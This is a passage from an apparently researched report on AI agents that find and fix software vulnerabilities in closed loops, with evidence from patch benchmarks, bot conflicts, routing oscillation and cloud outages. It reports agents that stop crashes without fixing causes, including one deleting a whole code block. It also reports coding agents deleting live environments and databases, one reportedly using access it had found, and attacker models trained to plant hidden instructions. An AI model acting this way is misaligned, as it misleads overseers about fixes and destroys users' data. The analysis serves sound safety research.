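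On 81 tasks, Codex stopped the crash but failed the fuller checks. In 41 of these, it had added a check in the code near the crash and left the cause in place. Other agents made more drastic changes. For example, Buttercup, a system from the 2025 DARPA contest, stopped an overflow in the network analyser nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

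The way Shen and colleagues selected these tasks makes them harder than ordinary repair work, but the gap between stopping a crash and fixing a fault also appears in other tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model in that study stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61 per cent of the time. The experiment's set-up also made a large difference, as telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

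PatchBench also gives the closest thing to a direct count of the faults that repairs introduce. Shen and colleagues ran the patched programs on harmless inputs while a detector checked for memory errors, and on average 95.7 per cent passed. In the remaining 4 per cent or so, a patched program had a memory error on an input that had been safe before the repair.

The true rate is probably higher. The inputs came from twenty minutes of fuzzing the program before the repair, so nobody searched the fixer's new code for weaknesses. A finder in a closed loop would search that code. The detector also misses faults that don't corrupt memory, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in.

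### The dispute over 1Password's figures

The worst results come from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-manager company 1Password. Its researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six newly disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They picked vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places, and expected the models to succeed more than 67 per cent of the time.

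The models wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080. Of these, 26.0 per cent fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1 per cent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or did both.

How that 53.9 per cent divides between residual and induced faults matters a great deal for a closed loop. The combined figure is only an upper limit on the share of patches that added a vulnerability, and the real share could be far lower. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability did so by blocking the known route to the dangerous code. They left the code itself in place, where another input might still reach it.

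The grading is another weak point. The figures come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, which explains that the same two models graded the patches and that the published rates average their verdicts. People looked at cases where the models disagreed. A fault that both models overlooked could therefore have counted as a clean fix, and a mistaken objection could have counted as a failure.

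Trail of Bits, a security firm, replied in September 2026 in a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The objections were that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, others forbade testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After excluding patches that seemed to copy the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 (86 per cent) blocked the supplied exploit.

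Trail of Bits itself warned that 86 per cent is far too generous as a measure of successful repair. PatchBench supports this warning, since the best agent it tested stopped nearly every supplied crash but still failed about four tasks in ten. The 26 and 86 per cent figures are compatible because they measure different things.

Trail of Bits had a stake in the dispute because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and 1Password's paper criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out the partnership and adds that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, still sides with the critics. Her post lists arithmetic errors and missing prior research, and objects that the "peer review" the authors mention came from three industry colleagues.

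1Password has since revised its article to acknowledge feedback that its constraints may have limited what the models could do. The company defends those constraints as plausible conditions for a developer with a budget and sometimes bad information. It also published all the patches and its testing software, and updated the paper in October. The headline percentages have not changed.

The critics are right that 26 per cent is a poor estimate of what agents can do when properly set up. But the misleading prompts are still informative, because in a closed loop the fixer gets its guidance from the finder, which can be wrong. When 1Password had checked the guidance, 31 per cent of patches were clean, compared with only 15 per cent when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair. A finder that reports a real fault but misdiagnoses it could therefore roughly halve the fixer's success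 rate.

### People also get repairs wrong

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, one of the harsher critiques, rightly objects that the study has no human baseline to compare with the 26 per cent. In the only two codebases where the study's evidence allowed a human repair to be checked, the Linux kernel and the web server freenginx, the maintainers' first fix was defective. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, but there are older and larger studies of human repairs.

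In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks put the chance that fixing a defect introduces another at 20 to 50 per cent. He based this estimate on his experience as a manager, not on data, and it covered defects of every kind. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues found that between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent of sampled fixes for bugs in released operating systems were wrong. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson found that about 7 per cent of the security patches they studied failed to close the hole completely, and about 5 per cent harmed the software in some way.

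The failure rate for official fixes in the P2Patch experiment was much higher than that 7 per cent. Iranmanesh and colleagues found an attack that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. They could determine what later happened to 23 of these gaps. Developers had closed 14, including the one in plexus-utils, after a median of just over two years, and the other nine were still open in August 2026. Attackers may be unable to reach some of the gaps in practice, and the 101 vulnerabilities were not a random sample. But the rate is probably higher mainly because the researchers searched for attacks that still worked, whereas most incomplete repairs are discovered only if somebody happens to attack them again.

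Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security fixes later turn out to be incomplete or open to bypass. This may be because agents are writing worse patches, or because finders are testing old patches more thoroughly.

Li and Paxson's 7 per cent and the 41 per cent of P2Patch repairs that the finder bypassed do not show that people are about six times as reliable. The human patches had been through whatever review their projects required and mostly faced no determined attacker afterwards, whereas the finder attacked the P2Patch repairs before any human had reviewed them. In a fair test, people and agents would repair the same faults, and both sets of patches would face equally strong attacks.

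### What the figures imply for *r*

None of these studies suggests that *r*, the average number of induced faults per repair, is close to 1. PatchBench's lower bound is roughly 0.04 for its tasks. If every harmful patch counted as one new fault, Li and Paxson's figure would be about 0.05 and Brooks's estimate would be 0.2 to 0.5. 1Password's ceiling is 0.54 if no patch adds more than one vulnerability. For *r* to reach 1 on 1Password's figures, every patch in the worst group would have to add nearly two vulnerabilities.

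Failed repairs are the larger problem. In P2Patch, the finder bypassed 68 of the 163 patches it attacked, so about 42 per cent demonstrably left the fault open. With an *r* of 0.05, each attempt would replace one fault with 0.47 on average, so the process would be stable but wasteful, taking about 189 attempts to clear 100 faults.

1Password's figures are worse, but their sum is probably still below the safe limit of 100 per cent. A patch that leaves the old fault open and adds a new one counts twice, so the two rates sum to 53.9 per cent plus the share of patches that did both. That sum would exceed 100 per cent only if more than 46.1 per cent of all patches, or about six in seven of the bad ones, did both. A loop with a competent finder should do better, since the study used difficult vulnerabilities and some deliberately wrong instructions.

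All of this assumes that the rates stay the same from round to round, but they may change. A fixer that keeps adding checks near the crash makes the code more complicated, which could raise *r*. The easy faults are also fixed first, so later repairs may be harder. But permanent proofs stop the fixer from repeating an old mistake, and better models should lower both rates.

No published study seems to have measured *r* over many rounds. In PatchBench, 1Password's experiment and the 2025 DARPA contest, each patch started from the original program. P2Patch carried the repaired program from round to round, but it stopped after four rounds and limited its finder to one weakness. Money is not the obstacle to a longer study, since the main P2Patch experiment cost only $211.

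Part of the difficulty is working out where a fault came from. If a finder reports a new fault in round ten, a patch from round three may have caused it, or it may have been there for years. Researchers could settle this by running the proof of the fault on every earlier version of the program, but they would still miss any fault that the finder did not catch.

Deciding what counts as a fault is harder. Shen and colleagues could compare each patched program with a correct repair they had prepared, and Iranmanesh and colleagues had attacks written in advance. Both depended on knowing the fault beforehand. When the fixer has just created a fault, nobody has prepared a correct repair or an attack for it.

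## How do two agents end up undoing each other's changes?

A firm may run several agents on the same software, and one agent may mistake another's correct repair for a fault and undo it.

Suppose an online shop pastes each customer's surname into a database command. The database reads an apostrophe as the end of a piece of text, so if an attacker types an apostrophe followed by a command, the database will run that command.

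1. The finder submits such a surname, downloads other customers' addresses and reports the fault.
2. A security agent makes the form refuse any surname with an apostrophe, and the finder's proof stops working.
3. A reliability agent, whose job is to keep orders flowing, sees that the form is refusing customers called O'Brien and D'Souza. It removes the check, and their orders go through.
4. The finder searches the changed code and reports the old fault again. The security agent now has the same code and the same report as in step 2, so it makes the same change.

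Each agent succeeds at its own job every time. Late readings made the filter swing, but they don't cause this conflict, because both agents act on fresh information. A better repair would be to send the surname to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats an apostrophe as an ordinary character. But neither agent has a reason to look for that repair, because its own cruder change already passes the only test it uses.

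### When a loop has to repeat

Call the current version of the code *s*, and let *F* stand for everything the agents do to it in one round. If they decide from the code alone and always decide alike, then

*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*))

If round 10 produces the same version as round 4, round 11 must produce the same version as round 5, and the loop repeats those six rounds forever. If the agents can only choose among a limited number of versions, they must eventually settle on one or start repeating a sequence of them.

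Language models often make different choices when given the same input, so the loop can end by chance. If the security agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding the better repair in each round, the loop lasts ten rounds on average. About 35 per cent of such loops would still be running after ten rounds, and the shop is open to attack for part of every round. An agent that remembers earlier rounds could also end the loop if it uses what it remembers.

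A more reliable remedy is a permanent record of failed tests, like the one P2Patch keeps of its bypasses. If every new version must pass every test in the record, a version that failed one can never return, and neither can a differently written version with the same flaw. But the record has to include both agents' tests. If it holds only the finder's proofs, it blocks the reliability agent's change, and Mr O'Brien still can't place an order.

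A record cannot resolve a conflict between the two agents' goals. Suppose the shop's older card terminals support only an obsolete encryption method that attackers can break. The finder's test fails if the server accepts that method, and the reliability agent's test fails if an old terminal cannot connect, so no version of the server can pass both. The record would end the swings by blocking every further change, but somebody would still have to decide whether to replace the terminals or accept the risk.

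### Repairing the damage but not the fault

If a system always restores the same version of an application, an attacker can break in the same way again. In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested a self-healing system from the Dutch research organisation TNO on a deliberately vulnerable web application. The application ran in a container, a sealed package that the system can discard and restart from a clean copy. When a monitor detected a break-in followed by malicious code, it triggered a restart. The restart removed whatever the attacker had installed but did not fix the fault.

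Gijsen and colleagues ran two kinds of attack ten times each, with two rounds of attack and repair per run. Every attack succeeded, and the system detected and cleared every one. Detection took an average of 3.2 seconds for one kind of attack and 3.8 for the other, and the restart took another 9 to 10 seconds. They conclude that the cycle of attack and repair "would run indefinitely" unless something else repaired the fault.

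In practice, the defence would slow down first. The monitor ignored repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds to avoid overreacting, so an attacker who returned straight after a restart could have had about 50 seconds before the monitor reacted again. After five restarts, the software that manages the containers also began delaying further restarts, as it does for any program that keeps crashing. Both limits are sensible precautions against a faulty repair system, but here they helped the attacker.

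The paper also reports that, in a mathematical model of four containers, three quarters could stay running and uninfected even if an attacker broke in within a minute and spread within 15 seconds. This requires a check about every three seconds. The experiment did not use four copies of the application. People wrote its attack scripts by hand, and it did not include the planned language-model attacker, so the results don't show how the system would cope with an attacker that changes its methods.

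### How often did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia has the best-documented case of automated agents undoing each other's work. Its bots are programs that make routine edits, and a *revert* restores an earlier version of a page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2016) examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over that decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The bot average was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one.

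Bots make far more edits than people, but reverts of other bots made up only about 0.2 per cent of bot edits on English Wikipedia, while reverts of other people made up 7.9 per cent of human edits. However, in 46 per cent of the pairs in which one bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Reverts were typically a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years.

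Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that hardly any of this was fighting. They studied 561,936 reverts between bots in seven languages and attributed about 96 per cent to maintaining links. When an editor renames an article, bots redirect the old links to the new title. If another editor later changes the name back, bots redirect the links again, which counts as a revert even though every bot did what its owner wanted.

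In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article, and only 1.5 per cent of cases belonged to longer exchanges. The difference from the 46 per cent probably comes largely from how reverts were counted. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted two bots as reverting each other even if the reverts were on different articles, and two bots that tidy links for years are bound to do that.

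Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the disagreement to links between languages and believed it had ended by 2013. But Geiger and Halfaker may have missed some conflicts because, although they checked samples of the actual edits, they sorted the reverts mainly by the descriptions that bots attach to their edits, which can be wrong. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references while labelling the edits as rescues. AnomieBOT restored the references, Cyberbot II deleted them again, and the two made 396 reverts across 15 articles before people noticed.

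In one genuine conflict, Mathbot rebuilt its lists of mathematical topics every day using a long form of link, and FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Their owners didn't disagree about the links, and nobody noticed the cycle for two years, presumably because it was slow and harmless. In another case, an administrator told Cydebot about a renamed category but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on, so the two bots moved the same articles back and forth.

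Only one of the cases described in detail involved a real conflict of goals. Mathbot's lists included links that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage, and other bots kept replacing them. Mathbot's owner insisted the links were useful. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. The bots could not have reached this solution by editing the existing lists.

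A permanent record of rejected versions can become outdated. When Wikipedia editors change an article's name back, for example, the old links become correct again, but a rule against returning to a rejected version would block the edit that restores them. Somebody therefore needs the power to remove outdated tests, but an agent with that power could restart the cycle.

The low rate of fighting may not carry over to finders and fixers. A committee approves each bot's task before the bot may edit articles, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. Agents in a closed loop would have no such supervision unless their owners built it in.

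### Three reasonable policies with no stable outcome

Internet routing shows that agents can keep repeating the same cycle of changes without a bug, a delay or a direct disagreement between any two of them. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, and each chooses its routes based on its own policy and the routes its neighbours currently offer.

*Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) describes a standard example called the "Bad Gadget". Networks A, B and C can each reach a destination directly, but each would rather go through one neighbour, perhaps because it is cheaper. A prefers to go through C, C through B, and B through A. The neighbour must itself have a direct route, since all three rank longer routes last. Starting with everyone on the direct route, they might change in this order:

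| Step | Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A switches to its favourite | via C | direct | direct |
| 2 | C switches to its favourite | via C | direct | via B |
| 3 | A's route is now too long | direct | direct | via B |
| 4 | B switches to its favourite | direct | via A | via B |
| 5 | C's route is now too long | direct | via A | direct |
| 6 | A switches to its favourite | via C | via A | direct |
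| 7 | B's route is now too long | via C | direct | direct |

After step 7, the networks are back where they were after step 1. A different order of steps would not help, because no arrangement is stable. If A goes direct, B will go through A, so C must go direct, and A will then switch to going through C. If A goes through C, then C must be direct. But C stays direct only while B goes through A, and B goes through A only while A is direct, which it is not in this case.

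Any two of these networks would settle on stable routes if the third kept its route fixed. A firm that tested its security, reliability and cost-saving agents in pairs could therefore miss a cycle that occurs only when all three run together.

Inspecting the policies in advance is difficult too. According to *A Survey on BGP Issues and Solutions* (2009), deciding whether a set of routing policies has any stable outcome is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Even when a stable outcome exists, the networks may not reach it. The survey also describes a more practical remedy, restricting the policies that networks may use. If networks choose routes according to who pays whom, their commercial hierarchy can rule out circular preferences. A firm could similarly rank its agents, so that the reliability agent may loosen a security check only in ways the security agent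 permits. This would prevent the cycle, but the firm would sometimes refuse valid orders.

### Agents that learn from each other

In all these cases, each agent keeps making decisions in the same way. If developers also train a finder and a fixer against each other, the agents' strategies can start to cycle.

The simplest example is a game in which one agent controls a number *x*, the other controls *y*, and the score is *xy*. The first tries to lower the score and the second to raise it. They are in balance when both numbers are zero. In each round, both agents take a small step of size *η* in the direction that improves their own result fastest:

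*x*′ = *x* − *ηy*  and  *y*′ = *y* + *ηx*

Squaring and adding these gives

*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²)

With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the balance point grows by about 0.5 per cent a step and doubles after about 140 steps. A smaller step slows the spiral but never stops it. By contrast, the filter always settled when the gain was low enough.

Taking turns helps only partly. If the second agent responds to the first agent's new position, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − *ηxy* stays constant, and for steps smaller than 2 the agents circle without moving steadily outwards or inwards. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results. Its formulas also show that, under turn-taking, the average of all the positions approaches the balance point, though the agents themselves never do.

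Training language models is much more complicated, and an attacker's success rate can fall even when it isn't cycling through the same strategies. A better test is to pit later versions of each model against earlier opponents. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, did this at OpenAI with a model trained to hide malicious instructions in text that other agents read. Its success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. But later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, so the swings reflected progress.

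Collapse was a more common problem in these experiments than cycling. Wallace and colleagues found that training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of tricks, and that using many defenders helped. However, the interaction may not be the cause. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 83 to 88 per cent of attacks ended up with the same opening when both models learned, compared with 80 to 92 per cent when the defender never changed. Halving the step size cut the share to 62 to 77 per cent, but also roughly halved the attacks' success rate.

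Averaging over time was more effective. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) generated the training examples with a running average of each model's recent versions instead of the newest version. Without the average, attacks on the finished defender succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time instead of 4.7 per cent on one set of harmful requests, and 49.5 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent on another. The researchers suggest that the newest models overfit to each other's latest changes, but they did not test this explanation separately.

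Another remedy is to keep training against old opponents, which serves the same purpose as a permanent record. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) stored attacks that had once worked and trained the defender on them again, while rewarding the attacker for variety. Current attackers succeeded against current defenders between 1.56 and 3.44 per cent of the time, and attacks from earlier rounds never succeeded more than 1.88 per cent of the time. The benefit of training against past opponents may be modest on its own. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), adding past opponents on both sides lowered attack success only from 28.1 to 25.8 per cent, whereas later training on examples of safe behaviour cut it to 0.2 per cent.

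The closest experiment to a finder working with a fixer is Pahwa, Ge and colleagues' *Peer Pressure* (2026), from Amazon. An attacker hid known types of weakness in working code changes, and a defender reviewed the changes. A single pair collapsed onto one strategy, so the researchers trained four attackers and four defenders and regularly replaced the weakest. The attackers' success rate against the original defenders rose from 19 to 37 per cent, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62 to 89 per cent. Against current defenders, the attackers' success rate averaged 14 per cent with no clear trend, which suggests that both sides were improving at a similar pace. The defenders never repaired the code, so no repair could undo another.

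## How has automatic repair turned small faults into large outages?

Cloud companies have let programs repair live systems without human approval for well over a decade, and they often publish detailed accounts when those repairs go wrong. These programs follow fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement, and they mostly repair servers and settings, not code. But they act on each other's output without a person in between, which agents that find and fix software faults still seldom do.

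The best-documented recent case is the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 PM Pacific time and ended at 2:20 PM the next day. Engineers had fixed the original fault by 2:25 AM, but the outage continued for another twelve hours as backlogs built up and automatic systems reacted to the fault, its repair and each other.

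### An old plan overwrites a new one

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the internet's address directory (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can respond. Those machines change often, so AWS automated the updates to the directory entries. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the addresses and the share of traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans one entry at a time. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one copy fails.

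On 19 October, two of the Enactors got in each other's way.

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started work. It was unusually slow and had to retry several entries.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. Enactor B took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
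4. Enactor B, having finished, ran a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. That included the old plan that A had just put into force.

The deletion removed every address from the entry, so nothing could find DynamoDB. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

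Each rule makes sense on its own. Deleting outdated plans is harmless if none is in use, which the check in step 1 was supposed to ensure. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, but this also made it possible for one to overtake another. A fixer that reads a file and spends twenty minutes on a patch could likewise overwrite another agent's newer change, unless it checks the file again just before saving.

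### Work that expires before it is finished

The second failure affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A manager program holds a lease on each physical machine, renews it every few minutes, and starts new virtual servers only on machines with a valid lease. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

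When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before the manager could complete them, and it queued further attempts. It was fully busy but made no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before limiting incoming work at 4:14 AM and starting to restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

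*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the name *metastable failure* for an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. A trigger starts the overload, here the loss of DynamoDB, and a sustaining effect keeps it going, here the repeated renewals. Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

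A simple example shows why removing the trigger does not help. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a minute and receives 80 new ones. Callers who get no answer within a minute ask once more and then give up. The service takes requests in the order they arrive and can't tell which callers have stopped waiting. A fault occurs in minute 1, and the service is back at full capacity from minute 2. The table compares a small fault, which leaves 20 callers unanswered, with a large one, which leaves all 80.

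| Minute | Small fault: answered in time | Small fault: left in queue | Large fault: answered in time | Large fault: left in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| 3 | 80 | 16 | 0 | 190 |
| 4 | 84 | 9 | 0 | 250 |
| 5 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 310 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 370 |

After the large fault, the service spends most of minute 2 on 80 requests whose callers have already stopped waiting for that answer. Meanwhile, 80 new requests and 80 repeats join the queue. From minute 3 on, every answer comes too late, so every caller asks twice. From minute 4, 160 requests arrive each minute and 100 leave, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. The fault lasted only a minute, but the extra load now comes from the repeats, which continue because the service is overloaded.

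The tipping point in this example lies between 22 and 23 unanswered callers in minute 1, if new requests and repeats mix evenly in the queue. More generally, if *N* new requests arrive each minute and each caller repeats an unanswered request *k* times, a collapsed service with capacity *C* recovers without help only if

*N*(1 + *k*) < *C*

If each failed request is repeated once and the service can handle 100 requests a minute, it always recovers when it gets fewer than 50 new requests a minute. Between 50 and 100, it works well until a large enough disturbance overloads it.

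At 80 requests a minute, emptying the queue would not be enough, because 80 new requests and 80 repeats would arrive in the next minute, 60 of them would go unanswered, and the collapse would start again. If the service also turned away half of the new requests for two minutes, the queue would clear and normal service could resume. AWS's engineers likewise both restarted machines and limited new work.

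In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar service that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Callers repeated each unanswered request every four steps. The service recovered after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the backlog grew without limit. They report that callers could prevent the collapse by waiting longer after each failed attempt. Serving new requests before repeats would also prevent it, without the extra waiting.

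Firms run their systems in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests from memory, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle.

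Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though they had to rely on judgement where the reports lacked detail. Such failures therefore seem to be a small share of all incidents but a larger share of the worst ones, including at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade studied. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures, and in more than half, engineers had to cut the load directly to recover. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining mathematical models, simulations and test versions of a service to predict when it is vulnerable, but they demonstrate this on a simple example.

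One of the 21 was the failure of Amazon's storage service in April 2011. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) explains that the service keeps copies of each customer's virtual disk on several machines. If one machine loses contact with another, it treats the other's copy as lost and looks for space to make a new one, which normally takes milliseconds. On 21 April, engineers upgrading the network mistakenly sent its traffic to a smaller backup network, which cut many machines off from each other. When the engineers restored the connection, all these machines searched for space at once and used up what was free. The machines kept searching without long enough pauses, and the rush of connections set off a rare bug that crashed some of them, leaving even more disks in need of new copies. About 13 per cent of the disks in that group of data centres stopped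 working. Engineers took almost eleven hours to stop the searching, and then had to move in servers from elsewhere in the region. They never fully recovered 0.07 per cent of the disks.

The copying rule was designed for the loss of a few machines, when copying quickly protects the data. When many machines lost contact at once, their rapid copying used up the spare space that the repair needed. AWS later planned to have machines first try to reconnect to the old copies, most of which still existed in this case.

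### Healthy servers taken out of service

By 5:28 AM on 20 October 2025, EC2 could start virtual servers again, but the program that connects new servers to the network had a large backlog. Some servers therefore went into service before their network settings arrived. Another program, which checks the health of AWS's load balancers (the machines that spread traffic across servers), could not reach them.

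In the third failure, the health checks alternated between fail and pass even where the equipment was sound. The system removed capacity from the address directory after each failed check and restored it after the next successful one. These constant changes overloaded the health checker and delayed its checks. The delays set off a stronger safeguard, which moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres and took more working capacity out of use. In some cases, too little capacity remained to carry the traffic.

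Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM they switched off automatic failover, which was removing the capacity. All the healthy equipment came back into service and the connection errors stopped. They left failover off until 2:09 PM, so people would presumably have had to respond to any real failure in the meantime.

Other automatic repairs also made things worse that day. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks led to the shutdown of servers inside Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, while new servers were still hard to start. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces a machine if its credentials expire. It started these replacements when no new machines were available, so some customers' databases were stuck partway through the process and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage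 ended.

Repair-driven oscillation was even clearer at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe from an internal report without naming the company. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. One day, several servers crashed. The others took on their work and became too busy to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep quickly but woke slowly, so too few were active by the time the replacements were ready. The replacements became overloaded in turn, and the cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

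The damage occurs because the sleep and wake-up commands take effect at different speeds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until pending wake-ups have time to finish. They proved that it always recovers once the crashes stop, assuming, for simplicity, that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. They did not need to know that busy servers miss their signals. This is encouraging because the operators of a finder and fixer may not know why the two agents are destabilizing each other either.

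### Repairs triggered by false signals

The gaming platform's manager treated busy servers as dead, and AWS's health checker treated unconnected servers as broken. Both repairs would have been right if the servers had actually failed.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, failed in a similar way on leap day in 2012. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* traces the failure to a program that ran inside each customer's virtual machine. When a virtual machine started, this program created a one-year security certificate and calculated its end date by adding one to the year. On leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program failed. The physical server waited 25 minutes and restarted the virtual machine, and after three failures it reported that its own hardware was broken. An automatic process called "service healing" then moved all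 the virtual machines on that server to other servers. There they had to create new certificates and failed again, so the repair process spread the false hardware reports from server to server. The cascade stopped only because Azure automatically switched healing off once enough servers in a cluster had reported hardware faults.

Microsoft's engineers then made the outage worse. In a hurry to deliver a fix, they sent seven clusters an incompatible combination of software versions, and every virtual machine in those clusters lost its network connection. They had tested the combination on one server but had not checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network.

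Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe another incident, in which a server overheated after an air-conditioning failure and a temperature controller put it to sleep. Because the sleeping server was doing no work, a load balancer mistook it for an idle one and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

These false signals were all accidental, but an attacker could create one deliberately. The attacker would not need a fault in the repair program, only a way to influence what it measures. If a system moves work away from servers that look unhealthy, an attacker might be able to make it disable itself by making healthy servers look unhealthy. Decoys in the 2016 DARPA contest misled rival systems in much the same way, causing them to waste attacks. Language-model agents may be easier to mislead because they also read error messages and bug reports, which outsiders can sometimes write.

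### How similar are language-model agents?

No operator seems to have published a first-hand account of a 2026 outage in which an AI operations agent made a live service worse by trying to repair it. The nearest first-hand accounts concern coding agents. In December 2025, an AWS tool that helps customers track their spending went down in one region. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the Financial Times reported that the tool was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Reuters reported that the Financial Times's sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

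Amazon answered in February 2026 that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had set up access permissions wrongly, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. The company also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can do this kind of damage only if somebody has given it too much access.

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane denied giving the agent that access and wrote that the agent had found it, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The hosting company later recovered the data. A single action did the damage, so no loop was involved.

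People can also cause outages when AI finds faults faster than they can repair them safely. In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages, and a failure at the US National Security Agency, to botched patches. AI had sped up the discovery of the faults, but people were applying the patches, including 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors at Bank of America. A director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. The evidence linking the outages to patches is weaker than the AWS and Microsoft accounts because it comes from officials and press reports, not published technical investigations.

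AI agents already work on live incidents, mostly as investigators. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at AWS that diagnoses alarms. About 96.9 per cent of its actions only read information, and an engineer decides what to do. In *Stories from the Factory Floor*, the software company LaunchDarkly describes three agents that go further, taking an alert to a proposed code change without routine human involvement, though they do not change the live service.

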